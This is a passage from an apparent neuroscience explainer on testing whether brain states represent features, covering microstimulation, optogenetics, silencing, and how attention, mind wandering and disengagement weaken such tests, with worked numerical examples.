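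Suppose the neurons that respond to ripe fruit fire more on trials when the monkey reaches. A shared cause such as hunger, or feedback from the decision, could explain this. Now suppose the experimenter tosses a coin before each trial and, if it lands heads, passes a weak current through an electrode to make these neurons fire more. Neither hunger nor the monkey's decision affects the coin toss, so neither a shared cause nor feedback can explain a difference between heads and tails trials. The fruit, the light and the rule for earning a reward are also the same on average in both sets of trials. If the monkey treats more fruit as ripe after heads, the current caused the change.

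A loud noise might also change what the monkey does, so the behaviour has to change in the way the supposed content predicts. If the neurons supply the information that a fruit is ripe, exciting them should make the monkey reach more often for both ripe and unripe fruit. A current that only disrupted its vision would make it reach for unripe fruit more often and ripe fruit less often.

An experiment of this kind has five steps:

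1. Record from a site and find out which value of the target feature its neurons prefer.
2. Predict which way the behaviour will shift.
3. Excite or silence the neurons on a random selection of trials, without changing the stimulus, the task or the reward.
4. Do the same at control sites whose neurons lack that preference.
5. Do the same in a control task that needs the same alertness and the same movements, but not the target feature.

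Drugs that silence neurons act for hours, so experimenters using them cannot randomise the silencing from trial to trial. Instead, they compare whole sessions with and without the drug, which makes the control task more important.

### Stimulating motion-sensitive neurons

In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated area MT while monkeys judged the direction of a cloud of moving dots. Neurons in MT that prefer the same direction lie together in columns, so a small current can excite a group with a shared preference. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the procedure. The experimenters looked for sites where the preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres, because they expected the current to excite neurons directly within about 85 micrometres of the electrode's tip. They placed the dots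 in the part of the visual field that the neurons responded to. On a random half of the trials, they applied a current of 10 microamperes for as long as the dots were shown.

The monkeys earned juice only for reporting the dots' real direction, so they had nothing to gain by following the current. In *Microstimulation in visual area MT*, a longer report on these experiments, Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992) found that monkeys earned less as the effect of the current grew.

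The current reliably changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites. At 29 of those 30, it made them choose the neurons' preferred direction more often. If the current had pushed choices in a random direction at each site, the probability of at least 29 of the 30 favouring the preferred direction would have been about three in 100 million. The 32 sites without a reliable effect are harder to interpret. The experimenters could check the neurons' preferences only along the electrode's path, so at some sites the current probably excited neighbouring columns with other preferences.

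With only two possible answers, the monkey can err in only one way. In 1994 Salzman and Newsome let monkeys choose among eight directions. Stimulation drew their choices towards the neurons' preferred direction, and they seldom chose a direction between that one and the dots' real motion. Because the error has a specific content, it is closer to what one would expect of a misrepresentation.

Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer as soon as they were ready. Stimulation sped up decisions in favour of the preferred direction and slowed decisions in favour of the opposite one. The current therefore affected even the trials on which the monkey chose the opposite direction, as extra evidence would, rather than simply overriding the dots.

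### Measuring the effect in units of the stimulus

Because the current acts like extra evidence, an experimenter can ask how much real motion would have had the same effect. Suppose a monkey's choices follow this curve:

P("right") = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2(*c* + *d*)))

Here *c* is the percentage of dots that move right together (negative if they move left), and *d* is the contribution of the current. The value of *d* is 0 without stimulation and 5 when the current stimulates neurons that respond most to rightward motion.

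| Motion, *c* | "Right" without current | "Right" with current | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2% | 5% | 3 |
| −10 | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| −5 | 27% | 50% | 23 |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 10 | 88% | 95% | 7 |
| 20 | 98% | 99% | 1 |

When no dots move together, the current raises the share of "right" choices from 50 to 73 per cent. Making 5 per cent of the dots move right together would have had the same effect. To bring the share back to 50 per cent with the current on, the experimenter would have to make 5 per cent of the dots move left together.

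An experimenter who tested only strong motion would find a difference of 1 or 3 points and might conclude that the current hardly matters. The value of *d* is a better measure of the current's effect because it is the same in every row. At one site in MT, the current had the same effect as adding 7.7 per cent to the motion, and at another it had the same effect as adding 20.1 per cent.

A current that only disrupted the monkey's vision would flatten the curve instead of shifting it. If the 0.2 in the formula fell to 0.1 and *d* stayed at 0, the monkey would still choose "right" half the time when there was no net motion, but its accuracy at 10 per cent motion would fall from 88 to 73 per cent. Experimenters therefore need to test several strengths of motion in both directions to distinguish a shift from a flattening.

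### Face-selective sites

Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, applied the method to faces, which are more complex than direction of motion. Two monkeys saw pictures, partly hidden by random pixels, for 54 milliseconds each, and looked left for a face or right for anything else. The faces included masks and sculptures, and the other pictures included bodies with the face cut out, so the monkeys could not succeed by distinguishing living things from objects.

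The researchers measured each site's selectivity as the difference between its average responses to faces and to other things, divided by the typical spread of those responses. They called a site face-selective if its selectivity was above 1. Stimulation shifted choices towards "face" at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites and at only one of the 55 others, which had a selectivity of 0.94. It did not reliably shift choices away from "face" at any site.

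They estimated the shift by fitting a curve of this form:

P("face") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bx* + λ*I*)))

Here *x* is how much of the picture is visible, with negative values for pictures of other things. *I* is 1 when the current is on and 0 when it is off, *a* allows for a general preference for one answer, and λ/*b* is the effect of the current in units of the stimulus. (In the example with the dots, *b* is 0.2 and λ is 1, which gives 5.)

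The experiment also varied when the current was applied. When it was applied in the first 50 milliseconds after the picture appeared, before visual signals normally reach this area, the size of the shift was not reliably related to a site's selectivity. From 50 to 100 milliseconds, when the earliest responses arrive, the correlation was 0.64. The current therefore mattered most when the neurons would normally have been responding to the picture.

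### Activating chosen neurons with light

An electrode excites whatever lies near its tip, but optogenetics lets researchers make individual neurons fire. They give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then shine light on the cells they want to activate. In *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019) did this in the primary visual cortex of mice. They trained seven mice to lick when they saw vertical stripes and to hold back when they saw horizontal ones. In each mouse, they then identified about 40 neurons that preferred each orientation, along with randomly chosen control groups of the same size.

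On some trials, they activated one of these groups with no stripes on the screen. One mouse responded correctly to the two orientation-selective groups in its first session. The other six first had several sessions in which faint stripes accompanied the light. After that, all six could distinguish the orientation-selective groups without stripes, but only one could immediately distinguish the random groups.

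The mice received water or a puff of air on these trials too, so they might have learned only that one pattern of activity meant water. To check, the researchers picked new orientation-selective neurons at a different depth, which they had never directly activated. Three mice distinguished the new groups within a session or two. A fourth did too, and the researchers had never shown it stripes while activating the new groups. Each new group preferred the same orientation as an old one, so the mice were probably using the neurons' normal role in vision. The comparison with random groups is weaker, because in the trained mice the light activated a smaller share of the random neurons.

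### Silencing

Exciting neurons shows that their activity can influence a choice, and silencing them shows whether the choice normally depends on them. Newsome and his colleagues tested this dependence in MT by injecting a toxin that destroyed two or three square millimetres of tissue. The next day, one monkey needed three to eight times as much motion as before to judge direction in the affected half of its visual field. In the curve above, the monkey reaches their criterion of 82 per cent correct at about 7.6 per cent motion. A fourfold increase would raise that to about 30 per cent.

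Two comparisons show that the monkey was not just unwell or distracted. It judged motion in the other half of the visual field as well as before, and it judged the orientation of stationary stripes in the affected half as well as before. Pohl and colleagues cite a similar result in people, in which magnetic pulses that suppressed the corresponding area specifically impaired motion perception.

However, an area might be necessary without supplying the relevant information. Newsome and colleagues point out that MT might only provide a general level of excitation that another area needs in order to judge direction, much as a television needs electricity. Stimulation is better evidence against this, because a general boost would not shift judgements towards the stimulated neurons' preferred direction.

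The evidence for number is much less clear. In *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, DeWind, Peng and colleagues (2017) used muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, in two parietal areas of two monkeys. The monkeys judged which display had more dots and, as a control, made about equally hard colour judgements. The drug impaired both tasks in parallel, so the simplest explanation is that these areas contribute something both tasks need, such as attention or the comparison of two quantities. Without the colour task, the result would have looked like good evidence that the monkeys judged number using number-tuned neurons. The result doesn't rule out a role for those neurons, since the drug silences every neuron it reaches, and the prefrontal cortex also contains number-tuned neurons.

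Silencing can also help to explain why neural activity predicts choices. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* reports recent experiments in which researchers recorded local field potentials from MT while two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and from V4 while two others judged forms. Local field potentials are voltage fluctuations that reflect the combined activity of many cells and the signals reaching them. The researchers measured choice probability, which is how well these fluctuations predicted the monkey's choice, before and after silencing the neurons around the electrode. If a fluctuation still predicts the choice once those neurons have stopped firing, their firing cannot be the source of the fluctuation. The paper concludes that decision-related signals from different sources appear in different frequency bands, which would give researchers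 a way to separate a neuron's influence on the choice from feedback.

### Tuned neurons that have no effect

Stimulating neurons does not always change behaviour, even when the neurons are clearly tuned to the feature. Cicmil and Krug (2015) describe two cases in their review of such experiments, *Playing the electric light orchestra*. Neurons in MSTd respond to a monkey's direction of travel, whether the information comes from the eyes or from the balance organs of the inner ear. Stimulating them changed the monkeys' judgements when the monkeys relied on vision but not when they relied on balance. In MT, stimulation changed coarse judgements of depth but not fine ones, although some of the neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance on the fine task.

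A badly placed electrode is unlikely to explain these failures, because the same method worked in the same area for a related task. Cicmil and Krug note that researchers seldom publish negative results, so tuned neurons probably influence behaviour less often than the successes suggest.

### Percept or movement

The monkeys in these experiments answer by moving their eyes, and MT influences the areas that control eye movements. In 1997 Groh, Born and Newsome found that stimulating MT changed the speed and direction of monkeys' eye movements as they followed a moving target. The current in Salzman's experiment may therefore have just pushed the eyes towards one answer. The fitted curve cannot exclude this, because a current that made the monkey prefer the right-hand target would shift the curve in the same way as one that added rightward motion.

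The best control was to move the dots outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons responded to. If the current had been moving the eyes directly, it should have worked as well as before, but the effect shrank greatly or disappeared. In the experiment on faces, "face" always meant looking left, and stimulating either hemisphere of the brain made that answer more likely. If the current had driven the eyes to the side opposite the electrode, stimulating the two hemispheres should have had opposite effects. The eye movements that Groh and colleagues altered also fit the idea that MT supplies an estimate of motion for several kinds of behaviour.

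These controls make it likely that the current changed the evidence on which the monkeys based their choices, but they do not show that anything looked different to the monkeys. People can describe what they experience, but their reports vary. Cicmil and Krug describe a patient who saw "blue, purple" when surgeons stimulated a site that responded most strongly to blue-purple. Stimulating face-selective regions has made some patients hallucinate faces, while others saw only a spot of light or nothing.

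In 2024 Elia Shahbazi and colleagues investigated how activating neurons in the inferior temporal cortex changes what monkeys see. They trained monkeys to report when light had activated these neurons while the monkeys looked at a picture. They then altered pictures step by step until the monkeys reported activation when there had been none. The altered pictures suggest what the monkeys saw during activation, although the two need not have looked exactly the same.

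### Spread to other neurons

Current from an electrode excites passing nerve fibres as well as nearby cells, and activity then travels along their connections. In one of the MT experiments, two sites only 250 micrometres apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions. If the current had spread widely, it would have excited both groups of cells each time. Raising the current to 80 microamperes removed the directional effect and made the monkeys less accurate overall, as one would expect if the current reached columns with many different preferences.

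Controls like these limit the direct spread of current but not the spread of activity through connections. Suppose a region receives signals from the neurons that guide the monkey's reach but plays no part in guiding it. Stimulating the fibres in that region could send signals backwards to those neurons, and the region would seem to influence the reach. Silencing the region is a useful check, because the reach should then be unaffected. Using light to stimulate only chosen cell bodies reduces the problem, but those cells still excite others. A successful stimulation experiment therefore supports a claim about the stimulated neurons together with whatever they activate.

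### Unnatural patterns

An electrode makes many neurons fire together in a rhythm that no visual stimulus would produce. Cicmil and Krug suggest that this unnatural firing matters more in later visual areas, where natural activity seems more widely distributed and more complex. Monkeys need thousands of trials before they can reliably detect weak currents in those areas without a visual stimulus.

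An unnatural pattern may also have effects that the neurons' tuning does not predict. Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) found in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* that stimulating face-selective regions strongly changed monkeys' perception of faces and did not affect their perception of many other objects. But it also changed their perception of apples, whose shape is consistent with a face, and even of some objects that did not normally activate those regions. Either these regions contribute to more than face perception, or the current creates activity that they would never produce by themselves.

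Marshel and colleagues tested how natural their patterns were in four untrained mice. They trained a classifier to distinguish vertical from horizontal stripes from the responses of neurons they never stimulated. When they activated neurons elsewhere in the area that were selective for one orientation, the classifier could usually identify that orientation from the unstimulated neurons. When they activated random groups, it did no better than with no stimulation. The activity therefore spread in a way that resembled normal vision, at least in the respects that distinguish the two orientations, though it could have differed in many others.

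Training animals to detect the stimulation creates a further problem, because they may learn to use activity that they would otherwise ignore. Amy Ni and John Maunsell trained monkeys to detect weak currents in the primary visual cortex. As the monkeys improved, they became worse at detecting visual stimuli in the same part of the visual field, and retraining them on the visual stimuli reversed both changes. The MT experiments largely avoid this problem, because the monkeys always had dots to judge and never earned a reward for following the current.

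### Compensation by other pathways

When researchers silence neurons and behaviour stays the same, another pathway may have taken over. The monkey with a small lesion in MT recovered completely within a week of daily practice. Another monkey lost all of MT on one side and recovered only partly, so areas outside MT can compensate for some of the loss but not all of it.

Compensation can also be much faster. In 2018 Christopher Fetsch and colleagues used light to suppress small groups of MT neurons on random trials. This biased monkeys' choices, but the effect weakened over tens of minutes and largely vanished when the dots stayed on for more than about a third of a second. In 2022 Danique Jeurissen and colleagues found that silencing LIP on one side biased monkeys' choices at first, but the bias faded while the neurons remained silent. Rapid compensation may therefore partly explain the earlier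 finding that monkeys judge motion well without LIP. Experimenters can reduce the problem by silencing neurons briefly and unpredictably, and by analysing the first trials separately.

These precautions do not help if the animal could do the task another way from the start. Liu Liu and Christopher Pack reported in 2017 that silencing MT could severely impair monkeys' judgements of motion or have little detectable effect, depending on what the monkeys had recently practised. If silencing an area changes nothing, this shows that the animal can do that task without the area after that training. The animal may still use the area when it is available.

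## Testing a system that is attending to something else

A monkey may sit facing a ripe fruit while two other monkeys fight behind its back. Light from the fruit still enters its eyes and its visual neurons still respond, but it listens to the fight and doesn't reach for the fruit. An experimenter who tested it at that moment might conclude that nothing in its brain is about the fruit's ripeness, although the monkey would have passed the same test a minute earlier.

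Attention is the selective processing of some contents over others, and it affects both kinds of test. Similarity tests become weaker because attention changes how strongly the brain distinguishes stimuli, and along which dimensions. Behavioural tests become weaker because the animal isn't doing anything about the feature that an internal state could guide. Pohl and colleagues point out that the brain may represent some features only when it has to. In that case, the inattentive monkey really would lack a state about ripeness, but it might have one as soon as it got hungry.

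### How inattention dilutes a result

Suppose a decoder reads ripeness correctly on 80 per cent of trials when the monkey is engaged in the task, and on 50 per cent, which is chance, when it is not. If *e* is the share of trials on which the monkey is engaged, then

overall accuracy = 0.8*e* + 0.5(1 − *e*)

The decoder scores 65 per cent if the monkey is engaged on half of the trials and 56 per cent if it is engaged on a fifth. In 100 trials, guessing gives 65 or more correct answers in only about two of every thousand experiments, but it gives 56 or more about 14 per cent of the time, so the experimenter could not tell the second result from chance. The experimenter would need about 430 trials to have a four in five chance of detecting 56 per cent accuracy at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

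The decoder would get about 16 of the 20 engaged trials right, and guessing does that well in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. If the experimenter can identify those 20 trials without using the decoder's results, they are therefore better evidence than all 100 trials together.

### Attention changes the distances between states

Suppose one neuron's firing rate depends on ripeness and another's depends on the light. When the monkey judges ripeness, the first neuron's rate differs by 4 between ripe and unripe fruit, and the second neuron's rate differs by 2 between sun and shade. When the monkey uses the light to judge the time of day, the differences are 2 and 4 instead.

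| What differs between two stimuli | Distance when attending to ripeness | Distance when attending to light |
|---|---|---|
| Light only | 2 | 4 |
| Ripeness only | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In a representational similarity analysis, the hypothesis that only ripeness matters correlates with the distances at 0.98 in the first case and −0.34 in the second, even though the neurons and the fruit are the same in both. The information about ripeness is still present in the second case, because the first neuron separates ripe from unripe fruit in any light, and a decoder trained in sunshine would work in shade if the noise were small enough.

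*Attention Selectively Reshapes the Geometry of Distributed Semantic Representation* (Nastase, Connolly and colleagues, 2017) reports a change of this kind in people. Twelve people watched two-second clips of animals in a scanner. The clips showed all twenty combinations of five kinds of animal, such as birds and insects, and four behaviours, such as eating and fighting. In half of the runs, participants pressed a button when the kind of animal repeated from one clip to the next. In the other half, they pressed it when the behaviour repeated. The clips were the same for both tasks.

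For each small patch of cortex, the researchers modelled the measured distances as a weighted sum of two predicted matrices, one based only on the kind of animal and the other only on its behaviour. Attending to behaviour raised the average weight of the behaviour matrix from 0.100 to 0.129. Attending to the kind of animal raised the average weight of the animal matrix from 0.049 to 0.071 and doubled the number of patches with a detectable animal structure, from 1,691 to 3,401. In the ventral temporal cortex, which researchers usually associate with animal categories, the distances correlated reliably with the animal matrix only when people attended to the kind of animal. An experimenter who ran only the behaviour task might have concluded that the region did not follow animal categories.

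The participants watched the animals closely in both tasks and detected repetitions with over 99 per cent accuracy. The experiment therefore compared attention to one property of an animal with attention to another. It had no condition in which people ignored the clips, so it cannot show how much of the structure would remain if they did. Early visual areas did not show the enhancement, but this is of limited help because states close to the retina are also the least likely to follow distal features.

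Attention can change the strength of a neural response pattern or its shape, and which change an experimenter detects depends on the distance measure. *Distinct attentional characteristics of neurons with visual feature coding*, a 2025 study of the primate brain, compares responses to objects that were the targets of a search with responses to distractors. In one class of neurons, the response patterns for different objects were farther apart when the objects were targets, both in V4 and in two regions of the inferior temporal cortex, TEO and TE. The angle between the patterns also grew in V4 and TEO, but not reliably in TE. If attention scales up every neuron's response by the same factor, the patterns move apart but the angle between them stays the same, so a measure that ignores overall strength would miss the effect.

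### Mind wandering

Experimenters can tell people what to attend to, but people's thoughts drift anyway. Studies usually find that the brain then responds less to the outside world. *Detection of mind wandering using EEG* summarises studies in which early electrical responses to sights and sounds, recorded from the scalp, were smaller during mind wandering. The P3, a later response that appears about 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus, was also smaller. *The neurocognitive consequences of the wandering mind* reports that the brain responds less even to painful stimuli, which people also rate as less painful when their minds wander.

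A weaker response does not necessarily carry less information about the feature. In *Temporal kinetics of brain state effects on visual perception*, Schmid, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to report whether a striped patch tilted left or right. After one in five trials, people rated how focused their thoughts had been on the task. When their thoughts were elsewhere, high-frequency activity over the visual cortex was weaker between about 110 and 170 milliseconds after the patch appeared. The activity was still larger for big tilts than for small ones in both states, though the statistical evidence for this was modest.

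Accuracy fell from 78 per cent on task to 58 per cent off task. The loss was reliable for tilts of 4.5 degrees or less but not for tilts of 7.5 degrees or more. The researchers estimated that people needed about the same tilt, just under 6 degrees, to reach 75 per cent accuracy in either state, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop. The safest interpretation is that people retain some sensory information about strong stimuli when their minds wander but use it less reliably.

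When people stop attending to a task, it also matters what their minds are doing instead. For *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking* (2025), Munoz-Musat, Le Coz and colleagues recorded from the scalps of 62 people who saw a rapid series of faces or digits. They had to press a button for every stimulus except a smiling face or the digit 3. Every 40 to 70 seconds, the researchers interrupted them to ask whether they had been focused on the task, thinking of something else, or thinking of nothing.

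When people were focused, a decoder could tell faces from digits about 200 milliseconds after the stimulus, and it continued to succeed at intervals until nearly 600 milliseconds. When they were thinking of something else, it still succeeded early but only sparsely later. When they reported a blank mind, it never did reliably better than chance, although the researchers gave it the same number of trials. But people with blank minds pressed the button on more than 80 per cent of the trials that required it, so they had not stopped processing what they saw. They may have processed less about it, because pressing only required them to notice that something had appeared. Scalp electrodes may also have missed patterns that electrodes inside the brain would have picked up.

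The early effects vary between experiments. *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity*, a 2026 review, describes both early and late responses as consistently reduced, but Munoz-Musat and colleagues found no early difference between focused people and people thinking of something else. Task difficulty and age may explain some of the variation. Long, Northoff and Fu (2025), in *Task difficulty modulates the effect of mind wandering on phase dynamics*, found that mind wandering made brain activity less precisely timed to external events in easy tasks but not in difficult ones. In *Oscillations of the Wandering Mind* (2025), younger adults' sensory signals became more variable before they reported mind wandering and, unexpectedly, larger on average. Older adults showed no sign of decoupling from the stimulus.

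### Stimuli that people fail to notice

People who are busy with one task often fail to notice something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Hense, Peters and colleagues (2026) used it to produce three different perceptions of the same picture in *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness*. People counted large black rectangles crossing the middle of a screen. In the background, a face made of 32 bright lines sometimes appeared among other lines for 300 milliseconds. The researchers told one group nothing about it, a second about the lines, and a third about the face. Most people in the first group noticed nothing, most in the second saw only lines, and most in the third saw a face.

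Compared with people who noticed nothing, those who saw lines had a stronger negative voltage at the back of the head from about 190 to 315 milliseconds after the face appeared. Those who saw a face also had a stronger negative voltage further to the right and towards the temple, from about 230 to 350 milliseconds, followed by positive voltages over the parietal cortex. An experimenter looking for a state that follows faces would therefore get a different answer depending on what people knew, even though everyone had the same image and task.

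The groups may also have directed their attention differently. People who knew about the face made larger errors in the counting task than people who knew nothing (13 per cent against 9 per cent), which would be expected if they gave some attention to the background. The researchers found no sign that counting performance accounted for the differences in voltage, but counting performance is an indirect measure of attention. They also excluded people whose later reports did not match their group, and the final analysis included 85 of the 123 people recruited.

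*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports that people who deny noticing a stimulus can still judge its features better than chance. It also describes earlier experiments where unnoticed line patterns evoked the same early electrical response as noticed ones, and the brain still grouped the parts of an unnoticed scene. But unnoticed words did not evoke a different response from meaningless strings of letters. Inattention therefore seems to interfere more with tests for complex or meaningful features than with tests for simple ones. Emotion may be an exception. In *Neural activities during the Processing of unattended and unseen emotional faces*, a 2022 meta-analysis, unattended emotional faces produced more activity in the right amygdala than neutral ones, although some individual studies found no difference.

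### Behaviour when the animal is disengaged

A distracted animal often still responds, which can mislead an experimenter more than no response would. In the stimulation example, a current in MT raised a monkey's share of "right" choices from 50 to 73 per cent when the dots had no net motion. If the monkey ignored the dots on half of the trials and chose at random, the current would raise the share only to 62 per cent. The same inattention would lower the monkey's accuracy from 98 to 74 per cent when 20 per cent of the dots moved together. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the neurons had a weak effect or that the monkey saw motion poorly.

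Researchers have usually treated errors on easy trials as isolated lapses, as if a biased coin determined on each trial whether the animal used the stimulus. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, tested this against a model with several hidden states. They used the choices of 37 mice in the International Brain Laboratory's task with the striped patch and the wheel. In each hidden state, the probability of a rightward choice is

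P("right") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄)))

Here x₁ is the contrast of the patch (negative if it is on the left), x₂ is the mouse's previous choice, x₃ is the side of the previous patch, and w₄ is a constant preference for one side. Each state has its own four weights, and the model also estimates how likely the mouse is to switch from one state to another between trials.

When the model had three states, most mice had an engaged state, in which the patch had a large weight, and two states biased towards the left or the right. The median mouse was engaged on 69 per cent of trials. It typically stayed engaged for about 24 trials at a time and biased for 12 or 13. If lapses occurred independently on a fifth of trials, their runs would average only 1.25 trials. One mouse was right on 80 per cent of trials overall, but on 90 per cent when it was engaged and about 59 per cent when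 it was not.

The model predicted new choices better than the lapse model did for every mouse. Response times, which the model did not use, also differed between engaged and biased states in every mouse, so the states are probably more than a convenient way of sorting choices. In a different task with people, models with two or three states also usually predicted choices better than the lapse model, but the two main states were both fairly engaged and differed in bias.

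Long runs of biased choices can also produce false positives. Suppose a neuron fires at 20 spikes a second when a mouse is drowsy and 10 when it is alert, and the mouse is drowsy on half of the trials. It turns the wheel left on 80 per cent of drowsy trials and 20 per cent of alert trials. Pooling the two states gives a choice probability of 0.80 for "left", although the firing rate cannot predict the choice within either state. Rescaling the rates for each stimulus does not remove this effect, because the state varies while the stimulus stays the same.

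Kam, Dao and colleagues (2012), in *Mind wandering and motor control*, found that off-task thought also disrupted how people adjusted their movements. A person who represents a target correctly may therefore still miss it because of poor control of the arm.

### Thinking about something absent

A monkey that ignores the fruit in front of it may be thinking about a fig it ate yesterday. Its internal state would then be about something the experimenter never varied or recorded.

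Suppose a person sees one of four pictures while imagining one of four objects, chosen independently. If an internal state copies the imagined object perfectly, its entropy is 2 bits, but it shares no information with the picture. Its sensitivity and specificity to the picture are both 0, as they would be for noise. If the experimenter knows which object the person imagined on each trial and calculates both measures for that object instead, they rise to 1.

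Experimenters therefore tell people what to imagine. In 2009 Mark Stokes and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to look at or imagine the letters X and O. A classifier trained on activity in the lateral occipital complex while people looked at the letters could also identify which letter they were imagining. This is an unusual case of cross-condition decoding, because the light from the letter is absent in the second condition rather than just different.

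In 2024, Varun Wadia and colleagues reported a similar result for single neurons in the ventral temporal cortex of people with epilepsy. About 80 per cent of the visually responsive neurons encoded objects by their position along particular dimensions of appearance. When people imagined specific objects, about 40 per cent of those neurons became active again in line with the same code. Perception and imagery therefore share part of a code, but a decoder's failure on the remaining neurons would not show that the person was imagining nothing.

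The shared code creates a problem for experiments on perception, because a decoder might detect an object that the person is only imagining. People sometimes confuse imagining with seeing, too. In 2025 Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues asked people to imagine a striped pattern while they looked for a faint one on a screen. People were more likely to report a real pattern when activity in their fusiform gyrus was stronger, even if the screen showed no pattern.

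Experimenters cannot tell an animal to imagine something, but they can reward it for producing the right internal state. In 2023 Chongxi Lai and colleagues did this with rats in a virtual arena. They first identified which patterns of hippocampal activity occurred when a rat was at each location. Then they disconnected the treadmill and used hippocampal activity alone to move the rat, or an object, through the arena. The rats learned to produce the pattern for a distant goal without going there, and could hold it for several seconds.

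### Keeping attention on the feature

The simplest remedy is to make the feature matter, for example by feeding the monkey only when it picks the ripe fruit. Long and colleagues' results suggest that a harder task should also reduce mind wandering. But a task brings back the problems of decision signals, movement signals and the effects of training. The experimenter also learns only what the animal represents when the feature is relevant, which may be more than it represents the rest of the time.

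Thought probes, which interrupt people to ask what they were thinking about, give the most direct evidence of where attention was, but they also disrupt it. In the experiment by Schmid and colleagues, people were less likely to report mind wandering on the trial after a probe, and a classifier indicated that they began to drift again within about two seconds. Probes also label only a small part of the recording. Munoz-Musat and colleagues asked about once every 55 seconds and applied each answer to the preceding 5 seconds, which covers about a tenth of the time. Classifiers cannot yet fill the gaps reliably: when the team trained them to identify the three mental states from brain activity, the median accuracy was 46 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for shuffled data.

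Researchers can measure pupil size without a report from the subject, so the method also works in animals. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* found that pupil size could help predict how well mice would perform in visual and auditory tasks. The relation is not simple. In 2015 Matthew McGinley and colleagues found that mice detected sounds best when their pupils were intermediate in size. In *Oscillations of the Wandering Mind*, younger adults' pupils were larger before mind wandering than before focused attention. Light also changes pupil size, so in a study that compares fruit in sun and in shade, correcting for pupil size could remove part of the effect being studied. Tracking gaze shows whether the monkey is looking at the fruit, but an animal can look at one thing while attending to another.

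No-report designs address a different problem, that reporting itself produces brain activity. *The No-Report Paradigm* describes a three-phase experiment by Michael Pitts and colleagues. In the first phase, people did a distracting task, and about half failed to notice an unexpected shape. The researchers then asked about the shape, so in the second phase people noticed it while still doing the distracting task. In the third, they had to respond to the shape itself. The P3 and fast rhythmic activity differed clearly between the second and third phases but not between the first and second, so they were related to using the shape in a task rather than to noticing it. An experimenter who relied on the P3 would therefore miss states about a shape that a person sees but has no reason to act on.

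The drawback is that researchers can't check what people noticed on each trial. Each person is also naive about the stimulus only until the first question, which draws attention to it.

### Selecting engaged trials

Models like the one fitted to the mice can infer engagement from behaviour alone, but a single trial provides little evidence. If a mouse is right 90 per cent of the time when engaged and 59 per cent when not, and the two states are equally likely, one correct choice raises the probability that it is engaged from 50 to only 60 per cent. Ten correct choices in a row raise it to about 98 per cent, provided the mouse stays in the same state throughout.

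Analyzing only the trials that the animal got right can create the correlation that the experiment is testing for. Even if a monkey ignored the fruit and guessed on every trial, a cell that fired before each "ripe" choice would seem to follow ripeness perfectly on the correct trials.

Selecting whole stretches of good performance reduces the problem but does not remove it. A monkey that is guessing will still get at least 8 of 10 trials right in about 5 per cent of blocks. In those blocks it averages 82 per cent correct, and the cell will match the fruit equally often. Selecting by performance also removes most of the errors, which are the trials where an experimenter could look for misrepresentation.

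A safer method is to decide whether a trial counts as engaged without using the choice on that trial. The experimenter can use neighbouring trials, pupil size, or performance on a separate task, and should then test the decoder on every trial in the selected period, including errors. Experiments that alter neural activity need a further precaution, because the intervention itself may cause errors that look like disengagement. *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis* (2025), for example, uses a hidden-state model to find stretches of good performance in mice, and the model includes a term for whether the laser that inhibits neurons is on.

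### People who cannot act

Some people with severe brain injuries cannot move or speak, so they fail every behavioural test whether or not they are attending. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman five months after a traffic accident. She was awake at times but showed no sign of awareness, a condition doctors call a vegetative state. The researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her house. Imagining tennis activated the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, and imagining her house activated regions that respond to places. Her brain activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers.

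In this experiment, the target feature is what the instruction names, although no tennis court is present. The brain activity serves as both the internal state and the behaviour. Critics objected that the word "tennis" might have produced the activity automatically. Owen's group replied that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds of each task, much longer than an automatic response to a word should. Pennartz and colleagues still consider such evidence not fully conclusive about awareness, because the cognitive processing might occur without awareness.

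In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues tried the same tasks with 54 patients, five of whom could change their brain activity on request. One of them then answered questions by imagining tennis for "yes" and the house for "no". He answered five of six questions about his life correctly and gave no clear response to the sixth. Guessing would get all five right about 3 per cent of the time. Answering also required more than imagining on request, because he had to recall the fact and choose the image that stood for it.

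In 2014, Lorina Naci and colleagues used a test that needed no instructions. They showed a short Alfred Hitchcock film to healthy people, whose frontal and parietal activity rose and fell together as the suspense changed. A patient who had been unresponsive for 16 years showed a similar pattern. Watching a film demands less of the patient than following instructions, but many features of a film change at once, so it is harder to tell what the activity was about.

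In the largest study so far, reported in 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues asked 353 patients to perform mental tasks during brain scans or scalp recordings. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands, 60 responded in their brain activity. Of the 112 who could visibly follow commands, only 43 did, so the test missed 62 per cent of the people known to be able to follow instructions. Some may have been asleep, tired or confused by the task, and others may have imagined the right thing without producing a detectable signal.

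### What a negative result allows

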